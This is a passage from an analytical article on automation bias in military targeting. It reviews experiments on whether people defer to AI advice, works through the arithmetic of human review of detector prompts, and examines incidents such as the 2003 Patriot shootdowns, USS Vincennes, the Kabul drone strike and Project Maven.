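The paper describes the analysis as limited to rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but it covers 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians. That is about the number of easier rounds with any AI advice, including advice that agreed with the participant. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of the experiment gave AI advice, so we would expect about 524 such rounds for the cadets (236 × 5 × 4/9) and 1,560 for the civilians.

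About half of those rounds had correct advice. The paper counts a round as algorithm aversion if the advice was correct and the participant didn't switch, even if they were right from the start. The table gives an estimate of how many people this affects, again assuming they were as accurate as in practice.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds with correct advice (estimate) | 258 | 796 |
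| Rounds classed as algorithm aversion | 229 | 718 |
| Rounds in which the first answer was already correct (estimate) | 199 | 414 |
| Rounds in which the participant rejected correct advice (estimate) | 30 | 304 |

By this estimate, cadets rejected correct advice in about 6% of all rounds and civilians in about 19%. The exact numbers are unreliable, but in most of the cases counted as aversion, the cadets were probably right to keep their own answer. The cadets may have been better than the civilians at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, which would strengthen the case that training can produce calibrated trust.

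Algorithm aversion does appear in an experiment with a cleaner measure. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants could revise an answer only when the AI disagreed with it. One group followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often than the other. In these extra rejections, participants chose their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time, over advice they knew was 85% accurate.

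### Labels on people in plain view

The experiment by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues comes closest to what a drone crew sees on screen, because it put labels on moving video. Cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy played a gunner using a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each clip of about 20 seconds, a person appeared and eventually produced either a weapon or a harmless object. The cadet could click to shoot or let the clip finish. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and the briefing warned that some civilians in the area carried weapons.

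In one series of clips, the person wore military or civilian clothes and had a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman had a gun or a phone. Each combination appeared with a correct label, with a wrong label and with no label, which made 24 clips. Each cadet watched 12 of them. The researchers had written the labels to imitate a real detector.

The first group of 54 cadets made the right decision 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with no labels and 75.9% with wrong ones. The researchers suspected the footage was so clear that nobody needed the labels, so they darkened and blurred it for a second group of 27. Overall accuracy fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect. The second group was right slightly more often with wrong labels (72.2%) than with correct ones (69.4%), presumably by chance.

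These groups were too small to rule out a modest effect. The first group made about 216 decisions with each type of label, so a difference of up to about eight percentage points could easily have been chance. In the second group, so could a difference of up to about twelve points. But if wrong labels had reduced accuracy by 18 points, as the robot's disagreement did among Holbrook and colleagues' students, the experiment would probably have detected it.

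The object the person was holding mattered far more. The researchers estimated that a cadet watching clear footage had a 94% chance of making the right decision about someone in military clothes with a rifle. If the person in military clothes held a camera instead, the chance fell to 32%. The camera had an unusual shape, and most cadets apparently took it for a weapon. Blurring the footage reduced the two figures to 87% and 20%. Correct labels could have prevented many of these mistakes, but they didn't measurably improve the cadets' decisions.

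Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues think the cadets hesitated to fire. They report that in the clear footage cadets were right 96.1% of the time about holding fire, but 68.9% of the time about shooting. These figures fit the camera result only if they are grouped by what the cadets chose to do, rather than by what they should have done. On that reading, the cadets were too ready to shoot, with or without a machine's encouragement. They were nearly always right when they held fire, but about three in ten of their shots were at someone holding a harmless object.

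Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after the first wrong one. Half the labels were wrong, so they would usually have seen one early in the session. Some felt no urgency, because the clips gave them plenty of time to look. When the footage was blurred, more cadets said the labels had influenced them, but this didn't show up in their accuracy. They also remained confident in most of their wrong decisions.

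### Why people deferred in some experiments and not in others

| | Could participants check the advice? | Feedback | Response to advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Only against their memory | None | Reversed 58–67% of answers when the robot disagreed |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Partly | In practice rounds | Changed 23% of answers after advice of any kind |
| Kahn and colleagues | Yes, in the rounds analysed | In practice rounds | Switched to a wrong answer in 8% (cadets) and 18% (civilians) of rounds with wrong advice |
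| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Yes, but less easily in blurred footage | Could often see that a label was wrong | No significant effect on decisions |

The simplest explanation for the differences is that people defer when they can't check the advice. Participants had the least evidence of their own in the robot experiments, where deference was highest, and the most in the Australian one, where any deference was too small to detect. The studies differ in many other ways, so comparisons within a single study are more convincing. People who were unsure of their memory deferred to the robot more often than people who were sure, and people who had done badly in practice changed more of their answers about aircraft. If the explanation is right, the blurred footage should have made the Australian cadets defer more. It apparently didn't, although 27 people are too few to be certain.

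During a single strike, a crew can check the label "truck" by looking, but may have no way to check a claim that the men inside belong to an armed group. They may also believe that claim more readily because they have just confirmed the label.

Expertise probably reduces automation bias too. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) tried to explain why some experiments on AI advice find this bias and others do not. Nine of the studies they reviewed found it. Four did not, and all four had tested experts on tasks from their own field. Among the nine, the evidence was much weaker when experts did realistic work and stronger among people recruited online, who had no stake in the task and wanted to finish quickly.

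This pattern supports defenders of current practice, who expect a trained crew doing its real job to check more carefully than a student or a survey participant. But it is based on only a few studies, and most of the experts in them probably had more time than the pilot of a small attack drone. Expertise also helps only with evidence it applies to. An experienced sensor operator can recognise a mortar tube that a student would miss, but may be no better than the student at judging whether an intercepted phone call came from the truck.

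High stakes don't seem to prevent deference. Participants in the study by Holbrook and colleagues had seen pictures of children and of a drone strike's aftermath, and follow-up interviews indicated that they took the decisions seriously, but they still deferred more than people in the other studies. They also had the least evidence to go on, so the comparison doesn't prove that stakes are irrelevant. People who badly want to be right but can't check may even be more inclined to trust an adviser. Laboratory experiments also can't reproduce the knowledge that a real person will die.

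People who can check a system's advice also tend to find out whether it is right. The Australian cadets could see when a label didn't match what a person was holding, so they quickly learned to distrust the labels. The students never found out that the robot's advice was random, and a drone crew may not learn that a label was wrong even after a strike.

Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. In the robot and aircraft experiments, participants gave an answer before they received any advice. A drone crew often sees a truck and the system's box around it at the same moment, so those experiments may underestimate how much a prompt would influence a crew. In the Australian experiment, cadets saw the label and the person together, but the labels were wrong so often that the cadets had good reason to ignore them.

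### When disagreeing takes more effort

Participants in the robot and aircraft experiments could reject advice as easily as accept it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when rejecting it takes more work. In the experiment, 2,784 Americans checked figures for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants had to correct any figure they flagged as wrong. This requirement led them to correct fewer figures and accept more wrong ones.

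Participants who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who favoured automation, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did. Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes in a separate survey a week earlier, so the task couldn't have influenced them. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect.

The West Point cadets were also fairly sceptical of AI. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than people, while civilians who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points. But a person's opinion of AI didn't predict whether they would follow wrong advice about an aircraft, so scepticism alone may not stop people from following it.

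Deciding whether to kill someone is very different from reading tables of emissions, and a crew may willingly make an effort that an online worker would avoid. But the difference in effort between accepting and rejecting a system's label can be much greater in a strike. A sensor operator may be able to confirm a label with one tap, while rejecting it could mean entering a different one, explaining the doubt to a controller and delaying help for soldiers under fire.

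The difference in effort between accepting and rejecting a system's prompt is likely to be greatest on small attack drones. After a Reaper crew accept a label, they must still complete several steps before a missile hits, which takes effort and gives someone else a chance to object. The pilot of a small drone with terminal guidance can accept a marker and do nothing more, but may have to steer by hand over a failing link if they reject it.

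### Accurate systems, missed targets and working crews

In all four studies, the advice was right only about half the time. The experiments therefore tested how people respond to poor advice, whereas the greater worry about drone crews is how they will respond to a wrong prompt after hundreds of correct ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

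This limits what we can conclude from the Australian result. Cadets who saw a wrong label within minutes of starting learned to rely on their own eyes. Nobody in the four studies made more than 12 decisions after receiving advice, which is too few to develop the habit of trusting a system that has always been right.

None of the studies measured omission errors well, either. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment couldn't detect them, because participants who received no advice couldn't revise their answers. The robot in the drone experiment gave an opinion every time.

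The Australian clips without labels come closest to testing whether people overlook threats that a system hasn't flagged. In the blurred footage, cadets had an estimated 87% chance of correctly shooting someone in military clothes with a rifle when the label was wrong, and 70% when there was no label. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is what we would expect if some cadets took a missing label to mean there was no threat. However, each clip drew attention to a single person, so the cadets had much less to overlook than a crew watching a whole street. Ziadeh and Knoche warn that people who tire of searching images may look only at what the AI has highlighted.

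None of the four studies tested working drone crews in combat, or even on their own equipment. The US Army study tested 22 drone operators in a realistic simulator, but it reported how much they trusted the alerts rather than how often they acted on wrong ones. No experiment published since appears to have tested whether serving crews follow wrong advice to fire, although armed forces may have unreleased results.

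## When a human check reduces wrongful strikes

Even without tests on serving crews, arithmetic can show what determines how many wrongful strikes a crew's checks prevent.

### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, a detector examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are hostile (a base rate of 2%). It flags 90% of the hostile vehicles and 10% of the others, which gives 18 true prompts and 98 false ones. It classifies 90% of the vehicles correctly, but only 15.5% of its prompts are correct (18 of 116). False prompts outnumber true ones because harmless vehicles are so much more common than hostile ones.

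Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives a medical example in which one person in 1,000 has a disease and a test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. About ten healthy people test positive for every sick person, so a positive result has only a 9% chance of being right.

A reviewer then examines each prompt, approving 90% of the true ones and rejecting 80% of the false ones. The example assumes that the crew strike every vehicle the reviewer approves. The table also includes a reviewer who approves 60% of prompts without checking, and one who checks everything but sees the same misleading picture as the detector, so rejects only 40% of false prompts. The fractions are averages over many such groups of vehicles.

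| | Hostile vehicles struck | Hostile vehicles missed | Other vehicles struck | Share of strikes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 18 | 2 | 98 | 15.5% |
| Careful reviewer | 16.2 | 3.8 | 19.6 | 45% |
| Reviewer who approves 60% unchecked | 17.3 | 2.7 | 66.6 | 21% |
| Reviewer who sees the same misleading picture | 16.2 | 3.8 | 58.8 | 22% |

The careful reviewer prevents four-fifths of the wrongful strikes and lets about two more hostile vehicles go. Even so, more than half of the strikes that still go ahead hit the wrong vehicle.

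The last two reviewers do about equally badly. The first doesn't look often enough. In the robot experiments, people gave up a similar share of the answers that the robot contradicted, though changing an answer isn't the same as failing to check. The second reviewer looks every time but shares the detector's errors, because a shovel that the detector mistakes for a rifle in infrared also looks like one to a person. More time with the same image would do little to reduce these errors. The reviewer needs different evidence, such as a view from another angle or an hour of watching what the men do.

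Software also protects people from the reviewer's mistakes. If the careful reviewer judged all 1,000 vehicles without a detector, with the same error rates, the crew would strike 18 hostile vehicles and 196 others. This supports the defenders' view that a crew can do better with a good aid than without one.

### The general formula

Let b be the base rate, h the share of hostile vehicles that the detector flags, and f the share of other vehicles that it flags. The reviewer approves a share d of prompts without checking. Among the prompts they do check, they keep a share k of the true ones and wrongly approve a share m of the false ones. Then:

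K = d + (1 − d) × k

M = d + (1 − d) × m

share of strikes that are right = (b × h × K) ÷ (b × h × K + (1 − b) × f × M)

It is easier to see what each part contributes by calculating the number of right strikes for every wrongful one:

right strikes per wrongful strike = (b ÷ (1 − b)) × (h ÷ f) × (K ÷ M)

With the careful reviewer, the odds are 20/980 × 9 × 4.5, or about 0.83. The detector multiplies the odds by 9, and the reviewer multiplies them by another 4.5. The reviewer's factor falls to 1.4 if they approve 60% of prompts unchecked, and to 1.5 if they make some of the same errors as the detector.

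Even occasional deference is costly. If the reviewer waves through just one prompt in ten, wrongful strikes rise by 40%, from 19.6 to 27.4.

A second reviewer who was equally good and made independent mistakes would multiply the odds by 4.5 again, and 79% of strikes would be right. If the second reviewer always agreed with the first, that share would not rise at all. The people who approve a Reaper strike may therefore prevent far fewer wrongful strikes than the same number of independent reviewers would if they all rely on the same video or label.

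### How the base rate and the threshold change the result

The same detector and careful reviewer would do far better if 200 of the 1,000 vehicles were hostile. In that case, 69% of prompts would be correct, as would 91% of the strikes made after review. With two hostile vehicles, the figures would be about 2% and 8%. A crew who learned to trust the prompts on a front line full of military vehicles could therefore be badly misled in a town with few hostile vehicles, even if the detector recognised each kind of vehicle just as well there.

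Engineers can also reduce false prompts by raising the detector's threshold. Suppose a stricter setting flags 70% of hostile vehicles and 2% of the others. With no reviewer, the crew would strike 14 hostile vehicles and 19.6 others. The looser detector with a careful reviewer causes the same number of wrongful strikes, but misses 3.8 hostile vehicles instead of six. A fair test of a human check should therefore compare it with software set up to work alone, which may have a much stricter threshold.

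If a military combines a strict threshold with a human reviewer, the false prompts that reach the reviewer are likely to be the most convincing ones. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with face-recognition software. The researchers showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of photographs, including pairs of different people whom the software had wrongly matched. The volunteers, who didn't know the software's verdict and so couldn't defer to it, accepted 21% of the false matches that would pass a strict threshold, compared with 8.5% of those that only a loose one would let through.

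The stricter setting still leaves fewer mistakes overall because the software makes about a hundredth as many false matches, although the reviewers remove a smaller share of them. The reviewers also recognised only 67% of the true matches, which suggests that the invented reviewer's 90% is too high. However, nine of the 12 pairs each volunteer saw showed different people, which may have encouraged the volunteers to answer "different".

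Edakoth and colleagues tested four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy and found that volunteers accepted nearly twice as many of the false matches from some as from others. A military that chose a target detector by accuracy alone could therefore end up with one whose mistakes its crews are bad at catching.

### When missed targets also cost lives

A hostile vehicle that escapes may go on to kill people. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula for weighing the two kinds of mistake. Applied to a strike, the evidence must be at least β times as likely to come from a hostile vehicle as from a harmless one, where:

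β = ((1 − b) ÷ b) × (harm of a wrongful strike ÷ harm of a missed target)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, β is 49 at a base rate of 2%. A prompt is nine times as likely for a hostile vehicle as for a non-hostile one, and a prompt that the careful reviewer has approved is 40.5 times as likely. Both ratios are below 49, so the crew would do less harm by not firing on this evidence. If a missed target does ten times as much harm as a wrongful strike, β falls to 4.9, and even an unchecked prompt would justify an attack.

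The careful review would still be worthwhile in that case. It prevents 78.4 wrongful strikes and lets 1.8 more hostile vehicles escape, so it reduces total harm unless a missed target is at least about 44 times as harmful as a wrongful strike. The threshold is 22 for the reviewer who shares the detector's errors. It is still 44 for the reviewer who approves 60% of prompts unchecked, because skipping checks reduces the number of strikes prevented and the number of additional escapes in the same proportion.

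When targets are common, a check can easily do more harm than good. If half of the 1,000 vehicles were hostile, the careful reviewer would prevent 40 wrongful strikes but let 45 hostile vehicles go. An air-defence crew facing a real missile attack may face a similar trade-off. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) point out in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that requiring a person and a system to agree may work better when what they are looking for is rare, while acting if either raises the alarm may work better when it is common.

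Most drone crews have an advantage over an air-defence crew, because they can often keep following a truck that they decide not to hit. If the truck was a valid target, holding fire is then a less serious mistake than it would be if the crew had only one chance to strike.

### When the reviewer is less accurate than the system

Suppose a much better detector flags 95% of the 20 hostile vehicles and 1% of the others, which gives 19 true prompts and 9.8 false ones. A weak reviewer then keeps 60% of the true prompts and rejects half of the false ones. Wrongful strikes fall by half, and the share of strikes that hit hostile vehicles rises slightly, from 66% to 70%. But while the reviewer spares 4.9 harmless vehicles, it also lets 7.6 more hostile ones go. If striking a harmless vehicle is as bad as missing a hostile one, the detector alone is better.

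Average accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a human check reduces wrongful strikes, though. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) summarises a proof that combining a person and an algorithm can't help if one of them is at least as accurate as the other in every kind of case. A sensor operator who is generally worse than the detector at recognising vehicles could still be a valuable check, because they might know that farmers in the district carry irrigation pipes on their trucks, which the detector mistakes for rocket tubes.

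When a person and an alert differ greatly in ability, combining them usually improves little on the better one alone. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best sensitivity the two can reach together, where sensitivity measures how well an observer can tell targets from everything else. If the person and the alert each have a sensitivity of 1, together they can reach about 1.3. If the alert has a sensitivity of 2 and the person 1, they can reach at most 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. These figures assume that the two have independent information and that the person gives the alert exactly the weight it deserves. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar reviewed, people tended to give too much weight to worthless aids and too little to good ones.

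When an operator and a detector rely on the same evidence, it is harder for the operator to judge how much weight to give the detector's output. Suppose 2% of the men a crew watches are armed, and a long dark shape in the infrared picture is four times as likely to appear if a man has a weapon than if he doesn't. Seeing the shape raises the chance that he is armed to 7.5%. If the detector then labels the same shape "weapon" and the operator counts the label as new evidence of equal strength, she will put the chance at 25%.

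*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a more capable AI can make a person less accurate if they ignore the overlap between its evidence and their own. If they also trust the AI fully, this can happen once they already have more than half of the AI's evidence. Some distrust then helps, because it offsets the double counting. But when Kong and colleagues analysed how 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help, too little trust was the clearer problem. The chatbots raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the chatbots' advice only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

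### What experiments on people and AI together have found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured the differences between groups in standard deviations (g). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23).

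When people were more accurate than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment included both cases. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

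The same pattern appears with newer AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI beat people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it favours letting a detector search the road while the crew work out who is in the truck.

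People and AI systems sometimes do better together than either does alone. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports a gain of about 10% when people managed stock with a language model.

Campagner and colleagues examined seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The final decisions were more accurate than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone in only three studies. The largest gain came in a small study of spinal X-rays, where clinicians and the AI were almost equally accurate alone (79% and 78%) and reached 88% together. In the four studies without a gain, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians who kept their own answer when the AI disagreed were wrong more often than right. With knee scans, for example, they were right in 202 of 440 such cases.

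A military could keep a similar count of how often its crews are right to reject a prompt, but it would have to allow for the base rate of false prompts. In the first worked example, a reviewer who decided by tossing a coin would be right in 84% of rejections, because 84% of the prompts are false.

Overall accuracy can also improve while the human check on the system gets weaker. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people. With AI assistance, people corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even when their overall accuracy rose. A drone crew could similarly make fewer mistakes while catching fewer of the detector's errors.

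Whether people can catch those errors depends on how often they make the same ones. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) paired people with image-recognition models and combined their answers by formula in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* When the two tended to make different mistakes, the combined answers were 4.2% more accurate than those of the better one alone. When their mistakes overlapped too much, the gain was 0.3%, which was not statistically significant.

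A person may be a better check on software than a second program. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared how well people and four AI models detected fake images. The models tended to get the same images wrong (correlations of 0.66 to 0.84), while people's results were only weakly related to any model's (0.26 to 0.34). But *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that in breast screening, tumours hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI. A few warm pixels in a drone's infrared video may be more like those tumours than like the fake images, because the picture may lack the detail a person or a program needs to judge it correctly.

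Most of these experiments measured general performance, whereas a reviewer of prompts can only cancel strikes. A check could therefore make a crew and its software less accurate overall and still reduce wrongful strikes, though they would also miss more targets.

### When a check helps, does nothing or does harm

A human check helps most when hostile vehicles are rare and the reviewer has evidence that the detector lacked. Both conditions may hold when a Reaper crew has followed a truck for an hour, because the crew may have watched men load it with crops.

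A human check doesn't reduce wrongful strikes if the reviewer approves every prompt, or if whatever fools the detector always fools the reviewer too. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measure a person's contribution by how unpredictable their decisions are to someone who knows the system's output. A reviewer who approves everything scores zero, so the measure can detect that failure. But a high score doesn't show that a check is useful, because a reviewer who ignores the system and tosses a coin gets the highest possible score.

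A check does harm when it lets dangerous targets escape and more people die as a result than it saves. It can also lead to more wrongful strikes if other people become less careful because they rely on it. In the worked example, the strict detector causes 19.6 wrongful strikes with no reviewer. If engineers chose the looser setting because a person would be checking, and that person approved 60% of prompts without checking them, wrongful strikes would more than triple, to 66.6.

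## Strikes and shootdowns in which people relied on automated systems

Inquiries into real attacks can establish what a system showed and what people knew when they fired, but they seldom record how often a crew checked its software, so they can't supply figures for the formula. The fullest inquiries concern air defence, where crews have used target-classifying software since the 1980s. No published inquiry has found that a drone crew fired on a wrong prompt, though one attack in Syria may have involved something similar.

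### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both airmen. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire after the battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight towards them.

The British board of inquiry published its findings the next year. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile based on its flight path, using criteria broad enough to cover missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The jet's transponder should have answered the Patriot's radio challenge and marked it as friendly, but it had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no proper link to a headquarters that might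 have known about the Tornado. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But the US Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

Firing was clearly a commission error, but it is harder to call the crew complacent, because they believed a missile was about to hit them and had very little information to check the label against.

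The second shootdown came ten days later, when an officer ordered launchers to "ready" and the system fired by itself. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the war, explains that the officer had been looking at a false ballistic missile track created by electromagnetic interference. The interceptor searched for the reported missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot. Nobody had decided to shoot at an aircraft, and Hawley doubts that the crew knew for certain they had hit one.

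An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. He thinks both crews did what their training and commanders had encouraged. The board may be right about the evidence, but in the seconds after a launch, an officer who has learned to trust a system has little reason to look for evidence against it.

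The Patriot's automatic mode was also poorly suited to the airspace over Iraq. According to Hawley, engineers adapted its logic from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot had to operate at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to intervene. After the 1991 Gulf War, in which the Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi missiles, the Army cut crews' training and assigned less experienced people to the job. A general later described the work to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

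Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and felt ignored, so he isn't a neutral witness. However, the British board independently reached the same conclusion about training and trust.

Coalition sorties also far outnumbered Iraqi missile attacks, which made it more likely that any given Patriot engagement was a mistake. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks during the invasion. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements, including the two shootdowns. By these figures, the Patriot wrongly attacked about one friendly sortie in 20,000, but those mistakes made up 18% of its engagements.

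After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask for permission. The Patriots did not fire again during the invasion, and Hawley says it was luck that no more missiles came.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighter jets also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

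The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Adm. William Fogarty, compared the crew's memories with data tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, speeding up and transmitting a code used by Iranian F-14 fighters. The tapes showed it climbing steadily and transmitting only a civilian code. Investigators thought the military code had probably come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. To keep querying the airliner's transponder, an operator had to move a marker by hand to follow the plane, and the marker had apparently stayed over the airport.

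The crew had several chances to notice the mistake. Small screens showed the aircraft's altitude, but the large display in front of the captain did not. None of the screens showed whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to compare successive altitude readings. A sailor checked the airline timetable but missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, judged that the aircraft was not a threat. The *Vincennes* sent repeated radio warnings, but most went out on a military frequency that the airliner couldn't receive.

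Fogarty's explanation was mainly psychological. Under the stress of the gun battle, and having heard early on that an F-14 was coming, crew members unconsciously distorted what they saw to fit that expectation. They also knew that hesitating could be deadly, because the year before, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors.

Later analysts suggested that the software may also have contributed. When Aegis merged its tracks with those of other ships, the airliner received a new track number, and its old number went to a distant American naval aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have received accurate data for that aircraft instead of the airliner.

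Kahn and colleagues use the *Vincennes* to show that people may reject a machine's correct judgment, but the case is a weaker example of algorithm aversion than their summary suggests. Aegis recorded a civilian code, but people chose the label "unknown, assumed enemy" because the aircraft had taken off from Iran. The crew thought they were repeating what the system showed, so they weren't weighing its advice against their own opinion and rejecting it. Telling them to trust Aegis more would hardly have helped, but a display with an arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending might have.

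### Uruzgan and Kabul

The next two strikes show the mistakes that drone crews and analysts can make on their own, even with hours to observe. Nothing published about either strike suggests that software recommended the target.

In February 2010 a Predator crew in Nevada spent more than three hours watching three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, for American special forces on the ground. Intercepted radio messages had suggested that the Taliban were gathering for an attack. Analysts in Florida watching the same video reported seeing children. The crew disputed this, and the ground force heard about military-aged men and, at most, adolescents. Two helicopters then attacked. The US military's inquiry found that they had killed up to 23 civilians.

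Maj. Gen. Timothy McHale, who led the inquiry, blamed the Predator crew for inaccurate and unprofessional reporting and found that they had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was harmless. He also faulted command posts for failing to pass on what they knew. When the helicopters fired, the vehicles were several miles from the special forces and had been driving away from them for some time.

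On 29 August 2021 a Reaper crew killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. American forces had intelligence that the next attack might involve a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul, and they followed one for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. He and his colleagues loaded what the Americans took to be explosives but were probably containers of water.

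The Air Force's inspector general, Lt. Gen. Sami Said, found no violation of the law. He attributed the strike to errors in carrying it out, poor communication and confirmation bias, which is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. The video his team reviewed showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch. Said stressed that the child was easy to miss in real time and that viewers had to be looking to notice.

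Automation explains little about either strike, apart from the fact that people were judging from a distance through a camera. Defenders of current practice see this as a reason to want more software. A detector that marked children on the video might have settled the argument between the people in Nevada and Florida, or drawn attention to the child in Kabul.

The two strikes are also a warning about how crews would treat such a detector. The tip about a white Corolla in Kabul worked much like a prompt. People took it as identifying what they were looking at and spent eight hours finding support for it. Watching a target for a long time gives a crew independent evidence only if they could still be persuaded that the target is harmless.

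### Barisha and Somalia after Maven arrived

The 2019 attack in Barisha is the closest publicly known case to an attack prompted by an automated system's mistake. Maven's part in it became public only this year, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which is Shabibi's source. Most American surveillance that night was trained on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound, but Maven picked out a vehicle about 300 metres away, and a helicopter attack on the vehicle killed two men.

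People noticed the vehicle because the software detected it. Nobody has published what happened between the detection and the order to attack, so it is unclear whether the software influenced that decision. The commander may have watched the vehicle on video and seen what looked like a threat to the raid. He may equally have heard only that a vehicle was approaching, without knowing that software had found it. With American troops on the ground nearby, he had reason to fear almost any vehicle, however it came to his attention. The US military opened a second review after the American broadcaster NPR investigated the survivor's account, but never released the results.

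Shabibi also reports that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven's introduction. According to Manson, Maven reached the Baledogle airbase there in December 2017, with models trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. The military won't disclose which strikes used the software, so comparing harm before and after that date is a reasonable start, but a rise could have several other causes.

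Nine months earlier, in March 2017, President Trump had declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which let commanders strike with fewer approvals and weaker protections for civilians. By the US military's count, strikes rose from 35 in 2017 to 63 in 2019. That 80% increase would be expected to cause about 80% more civilian deaths even if each strike was as dangerous as before.

Dividing the deaths by the number of strikes would account for changes in the number of strikes, but not for the effect of looser rules on which targets commanders chose. Human rights investigators were also paying more attention to Somalia by then, so they may have found deaths they would have missed earlier. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. If a military tries out new software where its rules are loosest,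 the software and the harm will tend to occur together even if the software did not cause the harm. American forces also made serious mistakes in Somalia before Maven, including a September 2016 strike that killed up to 22 members of friendly forces.

The comparison could just as easily miss a real effect. If Maven contributed to one strike in five and doubled the civilian harm in those strikes, average harm per strike would rise by 20%, which would be hard to distinguish from the effect of the new rules. If Maven instead halved the harm in those strikes, the average would fall by only 10%. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but that result is therefore as inconclusive as the observed rise in harm.

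Researchers often deal with this problem by comparing a place that has received something new with a similar place that hasn't yet. They can't compare Iraq and Syria this way because Maven arrived in both countries in the same month. A list of strikes showing which ones used Maven would be much more useful, since researchers could compare similar strikes carried out with and without Maven under the same rules.

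### The Minab school strike

Cruise missiles, not drones, hit the elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, but people involved in an unreleased Pentagon review have reportedly blamed the strike partly on too much confidence in AI.

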